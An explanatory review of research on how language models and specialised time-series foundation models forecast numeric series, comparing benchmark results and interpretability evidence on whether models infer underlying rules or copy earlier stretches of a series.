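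They argue that LLMTime works because language models tend to produce simple and repetitive continuations, and many real series are simple and repetitive. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model that tends to repeat earlier patterns will write 1.0, which is the right forecast for a series with a period of three. After 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, a simple continuation adds 1.4 to get 5.8.

To test the preference for simplicity, they generated noisy values of $x + \cos(x)$ and used a separate program to fit formulas of increasing length to the first 70% of them. The short formulas missed the pattern, and the long ones also fitted the noise. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to the continuations from formulas of intermediate length, which also generalised well. This is evidence about which continuations GPT-3 rates as likely, but not about how it computes them. Copying an earlier stretch of the series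 would produce many of the same forecasts.

Series that combine patterns were harder, and GPT-3 managed them only some of the time. To forecast a rising series with a yearly cycle, for example, the model has to look up last year's value and add the growth since then. Gruver and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to copy or add in one pass through its layers, but not do both in the same pass.

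They also gave GPT-4 the code for their synthetic functions and asked which function had produced a given series. It did much better than chance when it reasoned in writing, but it was better at continuing the patterns than at identifying them. A model's explanation of its forecast is therefore weak evidence of how it made the forecast.

### Removing the language model

Unlike LLMTime, GPT4TS and Time-LLM train new layers around the language model on the series to be forecast. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language model contributes anything to these two systems and a third, CALF. They built three altered versions of each system. One removed the language model, one replaced it with a single attention layer, and one replaced it with a single transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP).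 They then trained each version in the usual way.

Each system was tested on 13 datasets with two error measures, giving 26 comparisons. The best of three substitutes beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and GPT4TS in 19. If all four versions were equally good, one of the substitutes would come first about three-quarters of the time, or in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons. The GPT4TS result is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference. On one dataset of hourly readings from electricity transformers, GPT4TS had an average error of 0.420 with the language model and 0.422 without it. Time-LLM's 26 losses are harder to explain by the number of substitutes.

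Tan and colleagues also found that replacing the language model's trained weights with random ones had no effect on accuracy, so whatever it had learned from text wasn't contributing. Nor did the language models help when only 10% of the training data was available, when prior knowledge should be most useful. They also added a lot of computation. CALF has about 180 million parameters with its language model and 8 million without it.

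These systems don't read the digits as text, so the results don't show that a language model forecasts badly when it does. The finding matters more for interpretability. In a system like GPT4TS, the layers around the language model may be doing the forecasting, so a researcher could find an orderly pattern in the language model's hidden states that doesn't affect the system's accuracy.

### Language models against specialised forecasters in 2026

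Recent evidence on plain prompting is mostly unfavourable. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes prompted language models as sensitive to small changes in the input and less accurate than statistical baselines. The most useful comparison for current models is *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, October 2026). It uses 10,000 windows (a stretch of history plus the values that followed) from 20 public datasets covering, for example, electricity use, road traffic and solar power. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the history as a list of numbers and had to predict the next 30 to 900 values. Four time-series foundation models forecast from the same histories.

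The scores below are relative MASE. For each combination of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon, Liu and colleagues divided a method's average MASE by that of the seasonal naive baseline, then took the geometric mean of the ratios. A score below 1 means the method was more accurate than the baseline, which repeats the last season.

| Forecaster, from history alone | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps | Overall |
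|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| Toto-2 | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was about 5% better overall than a baseline that involves no learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 11% worse. Both models did better than the baseline on short horizons but worse on longer ones.

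The language models failed on longer horizons partly because they often lost count of how many values they had written, although the prompt gave the required number and told them to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number of values in about 40% of medium and long forecasts, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in about 2% of medium forecasts and 1% of long ones. Liu and colleagues cut extra values and padded forecasts that were too short. A model that has lost its place may also put a daily peak at the wrong hour, which increases its error even if it has recognised the daily cycle. Short forecasts almost always had the right length, so the first column is the cleanest comparison, and both language models trail all four specialised ones there too.

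The windows aren't a fair sample of ordinary series, because Liu and colleagues kept a window only if every specialised model they used for screening had an average error of at least 10% of the range of the future values. They didn't screen on the language models' errors, so the selection should make the specialised models look worse than usual, but those models still beat the language models. The filter's effect on the comparison with the seasonal baseline is less clear, so 0.953 can't be taken as GPT-5.6 Sol's typical performance on ordinary series such as monthly sales.

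The prompting method also matters. The language models ran at medium reasoning effort and returned a list of numbers without analysis, whereas LLMTime rescales the series and takes the median of many continuations. A better procedure might narrow the gap, though the gap is large.

*ChronoScribe* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a second, less reliable comparison with current models. In its system, a language model interprets the user's request and Chronos-2 produces all the numbers. The system's MASE was 4.20, while eleven directly prompted language models scored between 11.43 and 24.23. But TimesFM and Moirai scored about 16, no better than most of the language models, whereas versions of both were level with Chronos-2 in GIFT-Eval-CTX. The discrepancy probably comes from the set-up or from different model versions. The test was also small, with 460 items that covered other skills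 besides forecasting, and the table of errors includes no naive baseline. Still, as in GIFT-Eval-CTX, prompting a language model for the numbers worked less well than calling a good specialised forecaster.

### Could the models have seen the test series?

Most test series have been public for years, so a language model's training data may include the values it is asked to forecast. Gruver and colleagues doubted that this explained GPT-3's results, partly because nobody publishes data in LLMTime's unusual format. They also tested GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training data ended in September 2021: road traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC, and electricity use in Turkey. GPT-3 matched or beat the other methods on all three. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but three series with 30 test values each is a small sample.

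A model can have an advantage even when the test data comes from after its training period. Electricity use in Turkey presumably had much the same weekly and yearly rhythm in 2022 as in 2019, so training on the earlier years would help a model forecast 2022 even if it had never seen the 2022 figures. *It's TIME* (2026), which proposes a new benchmark, warns that test data from a separate period can still leak information in this way. It adds that leaks are harder to spot in time series than in text because a list of numbers has no recognisable content. The title of *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) makes a similar point. That paper cites an audit of published time-series models, which found that only a small minority of the datasets in circulation had never been in any model's training data.

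The specialised models have this problem too, perhaps more severely, since they train directly on collections of series. In GIFT-Eval-CTX, the language models couldn't beat the seasonal baseline on long horizons, so any memory of the series can't have helped them much. If the specialised models benefited from such memory, the true gap between the two groups is smaller than the table suggests. The windows come from parts of the datasets reserved for testing, but this prevents the problem only if every developer kept those parts out of training.

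These forecasts are usually called "zero-shot". Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that the term only means nobody adjusted the model's weights on the target series. A forecaster may still draw on text, on other series seen in training, or on similar series that it looks up as it works. Kong and colleagues want researchers who publish scores to state which of these the forecaster used.

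Another remedy is to test models on series that can't have been in their training data. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) uses random curves from Gaussian processes, which can be smooth, rough or periodic depending on the settings. It also uses stock prices from May to July 2025, which are later than the training data of the models it evaluates. The curves are a better test of pattern-finding, because short-term stock prices contain so little pattern that the last-value baseline is hard to beat.

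### Telling the forecaster about the future

Language models have an advantage over most specialised forecasters because they can read text. For example, a prompt asking for a forecast of a shop's sales can mention that the street outside will be closed next week, which the model couldn't learn from the sales history.

GIFT-Eval-CTX was built to study the use of such information. In its headline results, "effects" were added to the history in the prompt, and relative MASE improved from 0.953 to 0.565 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.109 to 0.781 for Claude Opus 4.8. But the effects came from the values to be forecast. A group of AI agents inspected and described those values, and a program computed the exact figures. The prompt gave the minimum and maximum of the coming values, the direction of the trend, and the start, end and size of unusual episodes, mostly in places where the specialised models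 had gone wrong. No real forecaster could have had this information, and the specialised models in the comparison didn't receive it.

Liu and colleagues say they set out to measure whether a model can turn a correct description of the future into numbers. Even that was sometimes difficult. The prompt stated the permitted range in the series' own units, yet Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within it in only about 60% of cases, compared with 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Descriptions of local episodes helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more with lasting shifts to a new level than with changes in a seasonal pattern, which require consistent adjustments over many cycles. On windows with a level shift, the descriptions cut its score from 0.890 to 0.294 (lower is better). On windows with a seasonal change, the score improved only from 0.975 to 0.914, and it got worse on long horizons.

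MoiraiAgent, which combines GPT-5.6 Sol with two tools, has the best score in the benchmark, 0.497. It first calls Moirai-2 for a forecast of the right length, then writes and runs code to edit that forecast according to the effects. Without the effects, it returns the Moirai-2 forecast unchanged and scores 0.782, so the improvement doesn't show that it can forecast better from history. Its edits can be crude, with flat stretches or straight lines where a real series would fluctuate. They are easy to inspect because the original forecast and the code that changed it both exist outside the language model. Explaining the original forecast would require looking inside Moirai-2.

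A fairer test supplies only what someone could have known beforehand. *Context is Key* (2024), an earlier benchmark, takes a similar approach by pairing numerical series with hand-written text that matters for the forecast. In some tasks, the text describes a change that the designers made to the series. The information thus comes from the scenario, as it would for a manager who knows about a planned closure, and isn't extracted from the answer. The text is still more reliable than most real news because its writers made sure it was relevant.

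*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), also from October, uses numbers instead of text. Each task contains the series to be forecast and one to five covariates, which are other quantities that influence the series and whose future values the forecaster knows. The series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and the designers imposed the effect of each covariate. In the history, the covariates temporarily move away from their normal values and the series responds. The forecaster must predict the response to one more such event.

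Here the language models did best. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the point-forecast error of the last-value baseline by 72.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 70.0%. The best specialised model, t0-gamma, reduced it by 58.4%. These percentages aren't comparable with the GIFT-Eval-CTX scores, because the last-value baseline ignores the season and the covariates and is therefore easy to beat. But the change in ranking is real, since the specialised models tested included some that can use covariates. One plausible reason for the change is that the task resembles inferring a rule from examples more than ordinary forecasting.

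Reasoning effort made a large difference to Gemini, which scored only 58.2% at medium effort. Claude took about 270 seconds per series at high effort, whereas most of the specialised models took less than half a second. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 120-million-parameter model can forecast 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. If the language models use their extra time to work out the effects of the covariates in writing, some of the mechanism lies in the text they generate, and a study of hidden states at a single token would miss it.

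The results also depend heavily on whether the future event repeats an earlier one. In half of the futures, called "Replay", the covariates repeat values from the history, so a forecaster can do well by finding the earlier event and copying the response. Claude scored 84.8% on these. In the "Novel" futures, the covariates go beyond their range in the history, and Claude's score fell to 50.3%. Gemini fell from 84.3% to 42.6%, and linear regression from 49.0% to −6.7%, which is worse than repeating the last value.

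With one covariate, Claude and Gemini both reached 75% on Novel futures. With five, Claude fell to 19% and Gemini to 15%, behind t0-gamma at 27%. As the number of past events grew, Claude's score on Novel futures rose from 24% to 58%. Scores on Replay futures barely changed for most models, since a single earlier event was often enough. Ashok and colleagues do not treat success on Novel futures as proof that a model has learned the true relationship, because the benchmark tests only a limited set of new values.

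## Do models infer the rule behind a series or copy an earlier stretch of it?

In WhatIf-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast the response to an event much better when the event repeated an earlier one. We would expect this from a model that copies, but also from one that has inferred a slightly inaccurate rule, since its errors would be largest on new values. For many series, both methods give the same forecast, so the forecast doesn't show which one the model used. After 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, a model may write 7 because it has inferred that the series alternates, or because 7 followed 3 twice before.

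Copying needs an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values, so it should improve as the history gets longer and fail when the series moves to values unlike any before. Inferring a rule needs only enough history to identify the rule, which then also applies to values that have never occurred.

### Copying as an algorithm

In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) implemented copying as a short program with no trained parts. The program compares the last few values of a series with every earlier stretch of the same length, then copies the values that followed the closest match. If it reaches the end of the history before the forecast is long enough, it repeats the copied values.

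Suppose the series is 2, 5, 9, 4, 2, 5, 9 and the program matches three values at a time. It compares the last three values with each earlier stretch of three that doesn't overlap them. The first stretch, 2, 5, 9, is at a distance of zero, and the second, 5, 9, 4, is at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2+5^2} \approx 7.1$. The program chooses the exact match and copies the values that came after it, so its forecast is 4, 2, 5, 9.

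In the series 2, 5, 9, 4, 12, 15, 19, the last three values are each ten higher than 2, 5, 9, which is still the closest stretch, though at a distance of 17.3. The program therefore predicts 4 again. But the steps between values are +3, +4, −5, +8, +3, +4, and the first +3, +4 was followed by −5. Repeating that step gives 14, which the program can't produce because 14 isn't in the list.

A model that answers 14 therefore did more than copy values. But it may have copied the step of −5 and added it to 19, so the answer doesn't prove that the model has a general rule for the series. Researchers have used lists with repeated differences to study Llama 3.1's internal computations.

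### The evidence from chaotic systems

The idea that forecasting models copy came from an earlier experiment, in which Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested Chronos on 135 simulated chaotic systems (*Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*). A chaotic system follows fixed equations with no randomness, but tiny differences in its state grow exponentially, so every long forecast eventually fails. The Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

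Zhang and Gilpin started each system from 20 points. They gave Chronos 512 values of one variable and had it forecast the next 300, a span of ten Lyapunov times. They also trained several other models, including a small transformer and a neural forecaster called NBEATS, on the same 512 values. The three largest versions of Chronos stayed accurate for longer than all of these except NBEATS, although Chronos's training data contained no series from such systems.

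Copying can work well here because a chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states. Since the equations are fixed, two nearly identical stretches continue in nearly the same way for a while. To see whether Chronos relied on this, Zhang and Gilpin measured how closely the last 30 values of each history resembled some earlier stretch. Chronos tended to forecast better when the resemblance was closer, and this relationship was stronger for Chronos than for NBEATS.

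That evidence is correlational. A very regular series contains close matches and is also easy to forecast by other methods, so some correlation would appear even if Chronos never copied. Comparing Chronos with NBEATS on the same series helps, but doesn't show what Chronos computed.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They cut the history into short blocks and shuffled all but the last one. When the blocks were long enough, Chronos forecast better from the shuffled history than from the last block alone. They take this as evidence that Chronos learns which values, pairs and longer combinations are common in the series. But each block still keeps its values in order, so a model could also find a match inside a block and copy the next few values.

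Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* by changing the series. On a plain sine wave, Chronos copied an earlier cycle and did well. They then scaled the wave so that its swings grew near the start of the history, and the end of the history resembled the beginning. Chronos matched the end to the beginning and wrongly predicted that the swings would grow again. Chronos-Bolt, a later version that relied mainly on recent values, did much better. Chronos could not make this mistake when the history had no growing stretch at its start.

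These constructed examples show that an earlier stretch of a series can lead Chronos to make the errors we would expect if it were copying, but they don't show how often it copies on ordinary data.

### A program without training beats trained models

Chronos often seems to copy, but a program that only copies can forecast more accurately. In 2025, Zhang and Gilpin ran their copying program on the same 135 systems. Given 512 values, it was more accurate than every time-series foundation model they tested. Its forecasts stayed within the error limit for an average of 2.15 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos, 1.07 for TimesFM-2.0, 0.92 for Time-MoE and 0.79 for Chronos-Bolt. It also needed about a millionth of Chronos's computation. When they added noise of about 10% to the values, its lead shrank, with an average of 1.04 Lyapunov times against 0.89 for Chronos and TimesFM.

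They also tried four other kinds of series: a simulated turbulent flow, heartbeat recordings, measurements from 28 connected electronic circuits, and a simulation of 23 connected oscillators. The table gives the mean absolute error at 50 steps, and lower is better.

| Series | Copying | Chronos | Moirai-2.0 | TimesFM-2.0 | Time-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 | 0.510 | 0.394 |
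| Heartbeats | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.799 |
| Circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.206 |
| Oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.624 | 0.070 |

Copying had the lowest error on heartbeats and circuits, tied with Moirai-2.0 on the oscillators, and came third on turbulence. The heartbeat result is uncertain because the standard deviation of copying's error is 0.315, about five times its lead over Moirai-2.0, and because Moirai-2.0 and Time-MoE both do better than copying when measured by squared error. The comparison also predates Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, which may do better.

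Most of the models that lost to copying (TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt) predicted swings that were too small, and their forecasts often settled quickly at the average of the series. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this partly to training. If a series is equally likely to be at +1 or −1 next, a forecast of 0 minimises the expected squared error, though the series never takes that value. Models trained on squared error, such as TimesFM and Time-MoE, therefore learn to give flat forecasts when they are uncertain. Chronos instead learns a probability for each numerical bin, so it can represent +1 and −1 as separate possibilities.

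Copying has its own weaknesses. Chronos beat the program when the history was short, so Chronos must have other methods besides copying. Zhang and Gilpin suggest Chronos continues the local trend. The program also works well only if the series keeps revisiting the same range of values. It would do badly on sales that grow every year, for instance, because last December's figure would always be too low for this December.

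A model can therefore score well on these tests without learning anything about the physics, although the result doesn't show that copying forecasts well in general. Even matching the long-run statistics of a series, such as which frequencies it contains, is weak evidence that a model has learned the physics, because a long enough copied stretch reproduces them too. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that a model can't pass by copying, such as inferring a quantity that the series doesn't show directly.

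### Do induction heads do the copying?

Zhang and Gilpin point out that their program resembles an induction head. Both find an earlier match and predict that what followed it will come next, but the program matches several values at once. They suggest that several induction heads together could do this too, which could explain why models trained on text can forecast numbers at all.

The mathematics offers some support. Instead of copying from the single best match, a program can average what followed every earlier stretch, giving close matches more weight:

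$$\hat{y} = \sum_j w_j\, y_j, \qquad w_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q - m_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the latest stretch, $m_j$ is an earlier one and $y_j$ is what followed it. When $\sigma$ is very small, only the closest match counts, as in the original program, and as $\sigma$ grows the forecast approaches a plain average of the $y_j$. If we replace the distance with the dot product of $q$ and $m_j$, we get the softmax weights of an attention head. A head could therefore perform soft copying, provided that earlier layers have gathered each stretch into one hidden state.

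But this only shows that a transformer could forecast this way. The benchmarks compare forecasts, and similarity between two procedures is not evidence that a particular model uses both. A direct test would be to disable the induction heads in Chronos or Llama during forecasting and check whether the model can still copy.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test like this on sequences of arbitrary tokens. When their induction heads were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. This makes the proposed link more plausible, but the test sequences repeated exact tokens, whereas in a real time series the closest match to 4.21 may be 4.19,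 which Llama encodes with different digits.

### Llama 2 and the logistic map

*LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious claim about a language model. The researchers wrote simulated series as three-digit numbers and gave about a thousand of these numbers to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, with no instructions or further training. Because they had generated the series, they knew the true probability of every possible next value. They compared these probabilities with the model's whole distribution, which they read off digit by digit, instead of checking only the value that occurred.

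One of their series comes from the logistic map, originally a model of population growth:

$$x_{t+1} = 3.9\,x_t(1-x_t)$$

Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.624, 0.915, 0.303 and 0.824. The values jump around and never settle into a cycle, so repeating the last value is a poor forecast. But each value depends only on the one before it.

In a noisy version, Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to $x_t$ before applying the formula. The formula's curve is flat at 0.5, so noise there hardly changes the next value, but at 0.1 the curve is steep enough to multiply the noise by about three. A good forecast should therefore be narrow after 0.5 and wide after 0.1. Llama's forecasts narrowed and widened in roughly the right places, so the model had learned more than the average next value.

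For most of the systems, the loss fell as a power of the number of values seen:

$$\text{loss} \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Each doubling of the history therefore reduced the loss by the same proportion. Liu and colleagues also compared the model with simple methods that learn from the same history. On the noisy logistic map, one baseline fitted a straight line from each value to the next, while another trained a small neural network afresh for each length of history. With long histories, Llama did better than the neural network, even though the researchers had built the correct bell-shaped noise into the network and Llama had to infer it.

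Llama was also tested on Markov chains, in which the next state is random but its probabilities depend only on the current state. The natural baseline is a bigram model, which counts how often one state has followed another. On random chains with four states, Llama's loss fell similarly to the bigram model's as the history grew. On chains with nine or more states, longer histories improved Llama's predictions little.

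### Could copying produce the same curve?

For chaotic systems without noise, it could. Zhang and Gilpin found that the error of their copying program also falls as a power of the history length, and they derived the exponent. A longer history contains more past states, so the closest one tends to be nearer to the present state. How much nearer depends on the dimension $d$ of the set of states that the system visits, which for a chaotic system need not be a whole number:

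$$\text{distance to the closest match} \propto n^{-1/d}$$

With two dimensions, four times as much history halves the distance. The forecast error is on average proportional to this distance, so it also halves. Across the chaotic systems, the measured exponents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the predicted ones. A power law in Llama's loss is therefore not evidence that it inferred the equations. It doesn't show that Llama copied either, since a method that fits a curve to the history would also improve with more data. Comparing Llama's exponent with $1/d$ for each system would be more informative.

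The copying program has more trouble with randomness. Suppose state A leads to B 70% of the time and to C 30% of the time. A program that copies from the last A gives either B or C a probability of 100%, however long the history is. Llama's probabilities are accurate, so it can't be copying from a single match. Zhang and Gilpin leave strongly random systems to future work.

These results don't rule out that a model looks up many earlier matches and pools them. The bigram model does exactly this for a Markov chain when it counts what followed every earlier A, which gives about 70% and 30%. For the noisy logistic map, a model could collect earlier values near the current one and use the average and spread of what followed. Its forecasts would then be narrow after 0.5 and wide after 0.1, even if it hadn't inferred a formula. Liu and colleagues didn't use pooled lookup as a baseline for the logistic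 map.

Their results on Brownian motion give some support to both explanations, inferring the rule and copying. In Brownian motion, each value is the previous value plus new random noise, and sometimes a constant drift. Llama's forecasts stopped improving after about 100 values, which they attribute to the series wandering away from its earlier values. That would hurt a model that looks up similar earlier values, but not one that had learned to add noise of a certain size to the last value, because that rule works anywhere in the series. However, Llama's forecasts were still close to the true distribution and had the right bell shape, which is hard to explain by lookup when the series has reached values it hasn't taken before.

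A better test would be to show the model values from only part of the logistic map's range, then append a value from the missing part and check whether the model predicts the correct next value. Liu and colleagues considered appending chosen values to map out the whole learned rule, but noted that an appended value would break the sequence. They treat the mechanism as an open question, which is more cautious than their title suggests.

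### An oscillator model opened up

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tested for a particular method inside the model. They trained 25 very small transformers on the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. Each transformer received a list of positions $x$ and velocities $v$ at equal time steps $\Delta t$, and had to predict the next pair. The exact rule is

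$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_n\\ v_n\end{bmatrix}$$

where $\omega$ sets how fast the weight oscillates. The four numbers in the matrix stay the same throughout a series. A model that uses this rule, which mathematicians call the matrix exponential method, has to work them out from the earlier pairs and represent them in its hidden states. A model that copies has no need for them. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with two approximate ones, each of which requires the model to represent different quantities.

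They set four criteria for deciding whether a model uses a method:

- A probe can read the method's quantity from the hidden states.
- Predictions are better when the hidden states encode the quantity better.
- The quantity explains almost all the variation in some hidden state.
- Changing the hidden state to encode a different value changes the output as the method implies.

Kantamneni and colleagues developed these criteria on an easier task, inferring $w$ from pairs that obey $y = wx$. The larger models usually encoded $w$ clearly, but being able to read $w$ from the hidden states was a poor guide to the effect of changing it. When they edited the hidden states to encode $w = 0.5$, the outputs changed fully as intended in only 4 of 25 models and partly in another 5. The other 16 may not have used the encoded $w$, or the edit may have missed the part of the state that affected the output.

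For the oscillator, probes could recover the quantities used by all three methods. The matrix from the matrix exponential method was encoded best, and its encoding was most closely related to accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude from both correlational and causal tests that the transformers use this method.

This is better evidence of a rule than any forecast, because it includes tests of what the hidden states contain and what they do. However, the probes alone can't cleanly distinguish the three methods, because all three depend on the same frequency and time step, and one of the approximations approaches the exact matrix as it gains terms. Copying also wasn't among the candidates, though a copier could forecast an oscillator after one full cycle because the motion repeats.

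These transformers also had much less to infer from the prompt than Llama did. Every series they trained on obeyed the same law, so they could learn its form during training and infer only the frequency and time step from the prompt. Llama hadn't trained on thousands of logistic maps, so it had to infer more of the rule from its prompt.

### What simplified attention cannot do

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, approached the question with a theorem. It concerns autoregressive processes, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values plus random noise:

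$$x_{t+1} = \rho_1 x_t + \rho_2 x_{t-1} + \dots + \rho_p x_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

For example, if $p = 1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.8$, the best forecast after a value of 10 is 8. The best linear predictor uses these weights, so its only error is the noise $\varepsilon$, which has variance $\sigma^2$.

The theorem compares this predictor with one layer of linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax. Each earlier position contributes in direct proportion to the product of its key and the current query. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any finite history of length $n$, even the best choice of attention weights leaves an average squared error of at least

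$$\sigma^2 + \rho^\top \Delta_n\, \rho$$

where the second term is always positive. For a process with normally distributed noise, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the attention layer approaches the linear predictor only as the history becomes very long.

This is because the layer's weights depend on averages of products of values across the history, and these averages vary from one history to another, so the layer can't apply fixed weights such as 0.8 to the latest values. A longer history makes the averages more stable. Adding layers can reduce the error, but not below that of the linear predictor.

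No model can beat the best linear predictor on these series, because the noise is unpredictable. The theorem shows that one layer of linear attention can't even match that predictor. Zhou and colleagues also prove that forecasts collapse towards the mean when each prediction becomes an input to the next. Correct forecasts can also approach the mean, as in the example above, where they are 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, and the mean is zero. The attention layer does worse because its error typically reaches a given level sooner.

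The theorem is much narrower than the title's question about why transformers fail. It doesn't cover softmax attention or MLP layers, which real language models contain and which Zhou and colleagues suggest may both matter for forecasting. It also applies only to linear series. On the logistic map, the next value is a hump-shaped function of the current one, so a linear predictor that uses only the current value does poorly and a more flexible model could do better.

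Ke, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Curse of Attention* that a form of softmax attention fails to learn from the latest value when the next value has the opposite sign, a case that a simple linear model handles. But their network is heavily simplified, and their theory describes very wide networks during training, so it may not apply to a pretrained language model.

Newer work suggests that removing the softmax changes the problem considerably. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied models that see pairs of inputs and outputs, infer the linear relationship, and predict the output for a new input, the query. Most earlier theory assumed that the inputs were independent, which neighbouring values in a time series are not. When only the inputs in the prompt are correlated, a prompt with $\ell$ examples is worth as much as a shorter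 one with independent examples:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

In this formula $\rho$ is the variance of the noise, and $k_2$ measures the correlation between inputs, which rises from 1 when they are independent. If $\rho = 0.5$ and $k_2 = 3$, then 100 correlated examples are equivalent to about 43 independent ones. The formula comes from a model of linear attention and assumes that the correlations span a short distance compared with the length of the prompt.

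If the query is also correlated with the examples before it, the error falls. This is closer to forecasting, where the latest value usually resembles the ones just before it. Letey and colleagues found that the gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention. They suggest that softmax attention can concentrate on the examples most relevant to the query, while linear attention has to compress them all into a few averages. Their task is regression, so the size of the gain may not carry over to forecasting. But copying also requires concentrating on the closest earlier match, so we can't use a theorem about linear attention to predict how well a standard transformer would copy.

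## How does a language model get from "1, 2, 3" to "4"?

A model that continues "1, 2, 3" with 4 may have memorised the string, or it may have components that turn any number into the next one. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for such components in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Researchers number both layers and heads from zero, so head 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer.

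### Cutting the model down to a circuit

Lan and colleagues compared sequences of numerals, number words and months that advanced in steps of one and went no further than the twelfth item. A component that matters for both "2, 3, 4" and "February, March, April" is unlikely to store one particular string.

Each prompt contained four members of a sequence scattered among other words. In one, four people are "born in" 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the text ends with "Elizabeth born in". The model has to find the numbers before it can continue them with 6. Each kind of sequence had 1,536 prompts, all built from templates that GPT-2 Small handled well. The score was the logit of the right answer (6) minus the logit of the last number shown (5), as a percentage of the same difference in the intact model.

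For every prompt, the researchers also made a corrupted copy with random numbers in place of the sequence, so 1, 2, 3 might become 8, 1, 4. A corrupted prompt still contains numbers but has no sequence to continue. Replacing a component's output with its average over the corrupted prompts removes what it contributes about the sequence but keeps much of what it contributes about numbers in general.

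Lan and colleagues started with all 144 heads and 12 MLPs and overwrote one component at a time, working back from the last layer. If the score stayed above 80%, they left that component out for good. Otherwise, they restored it. They then swept forwards and backwards through the layers in turn until a sweep removed nothing. They pruned the connections between the remaining components in a similar way.

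This produced one circuit for each kind of sequence, and the circuits overlap. The table shows how well each circuit works when everything outside it is overwritten. The last row is a control, a published circuit for identifying who receives an object in a sentence.

| Circuit left running | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
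| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Who receives the object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

A score above 100% means that the right answer led by more in the pruned model than in the intact one, presumably because pruning also removed components that worked against it. The numerals circuit can continue months, but the months circuit is poor at numerals, so the three tasks share components but don't all use the same circuit. The search can also end in slightly different circuits with similar scores, though Lan and colleagues report that the most important heads appear in most of them.

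### What the components seem to do

In the proposed circuit, heads 1.5 and 4.4 detect the members of the sequence, and head 7.11 brings information about them to the last position in the prompt. Head 9.1 then picks out the latest member, and the MLP in layer 9 is mainly responsible for producing the next one.

The evidence for the early stages comes from the heads' attention patterns. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, head 1.5 linked months to earlier months and numerals to earlier numerals, while head 4.4 linked only the months. Head 4.4 therefore seems to respond to neighbouring members of an ordered sequence, and head 1.5 to any items of the same type. At the last position, head 7.11 attends to all the members of the sequence but more to the recent ones, and head 9.1 attends almost entirely to the latest.

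The researchers tested how much the model depends on each head by ablating (removing) it. The first figure in each cell below is the drop in score when they removed the head from the pruned circuit, and the second is the drop when they removed it from the whole model.

| Removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
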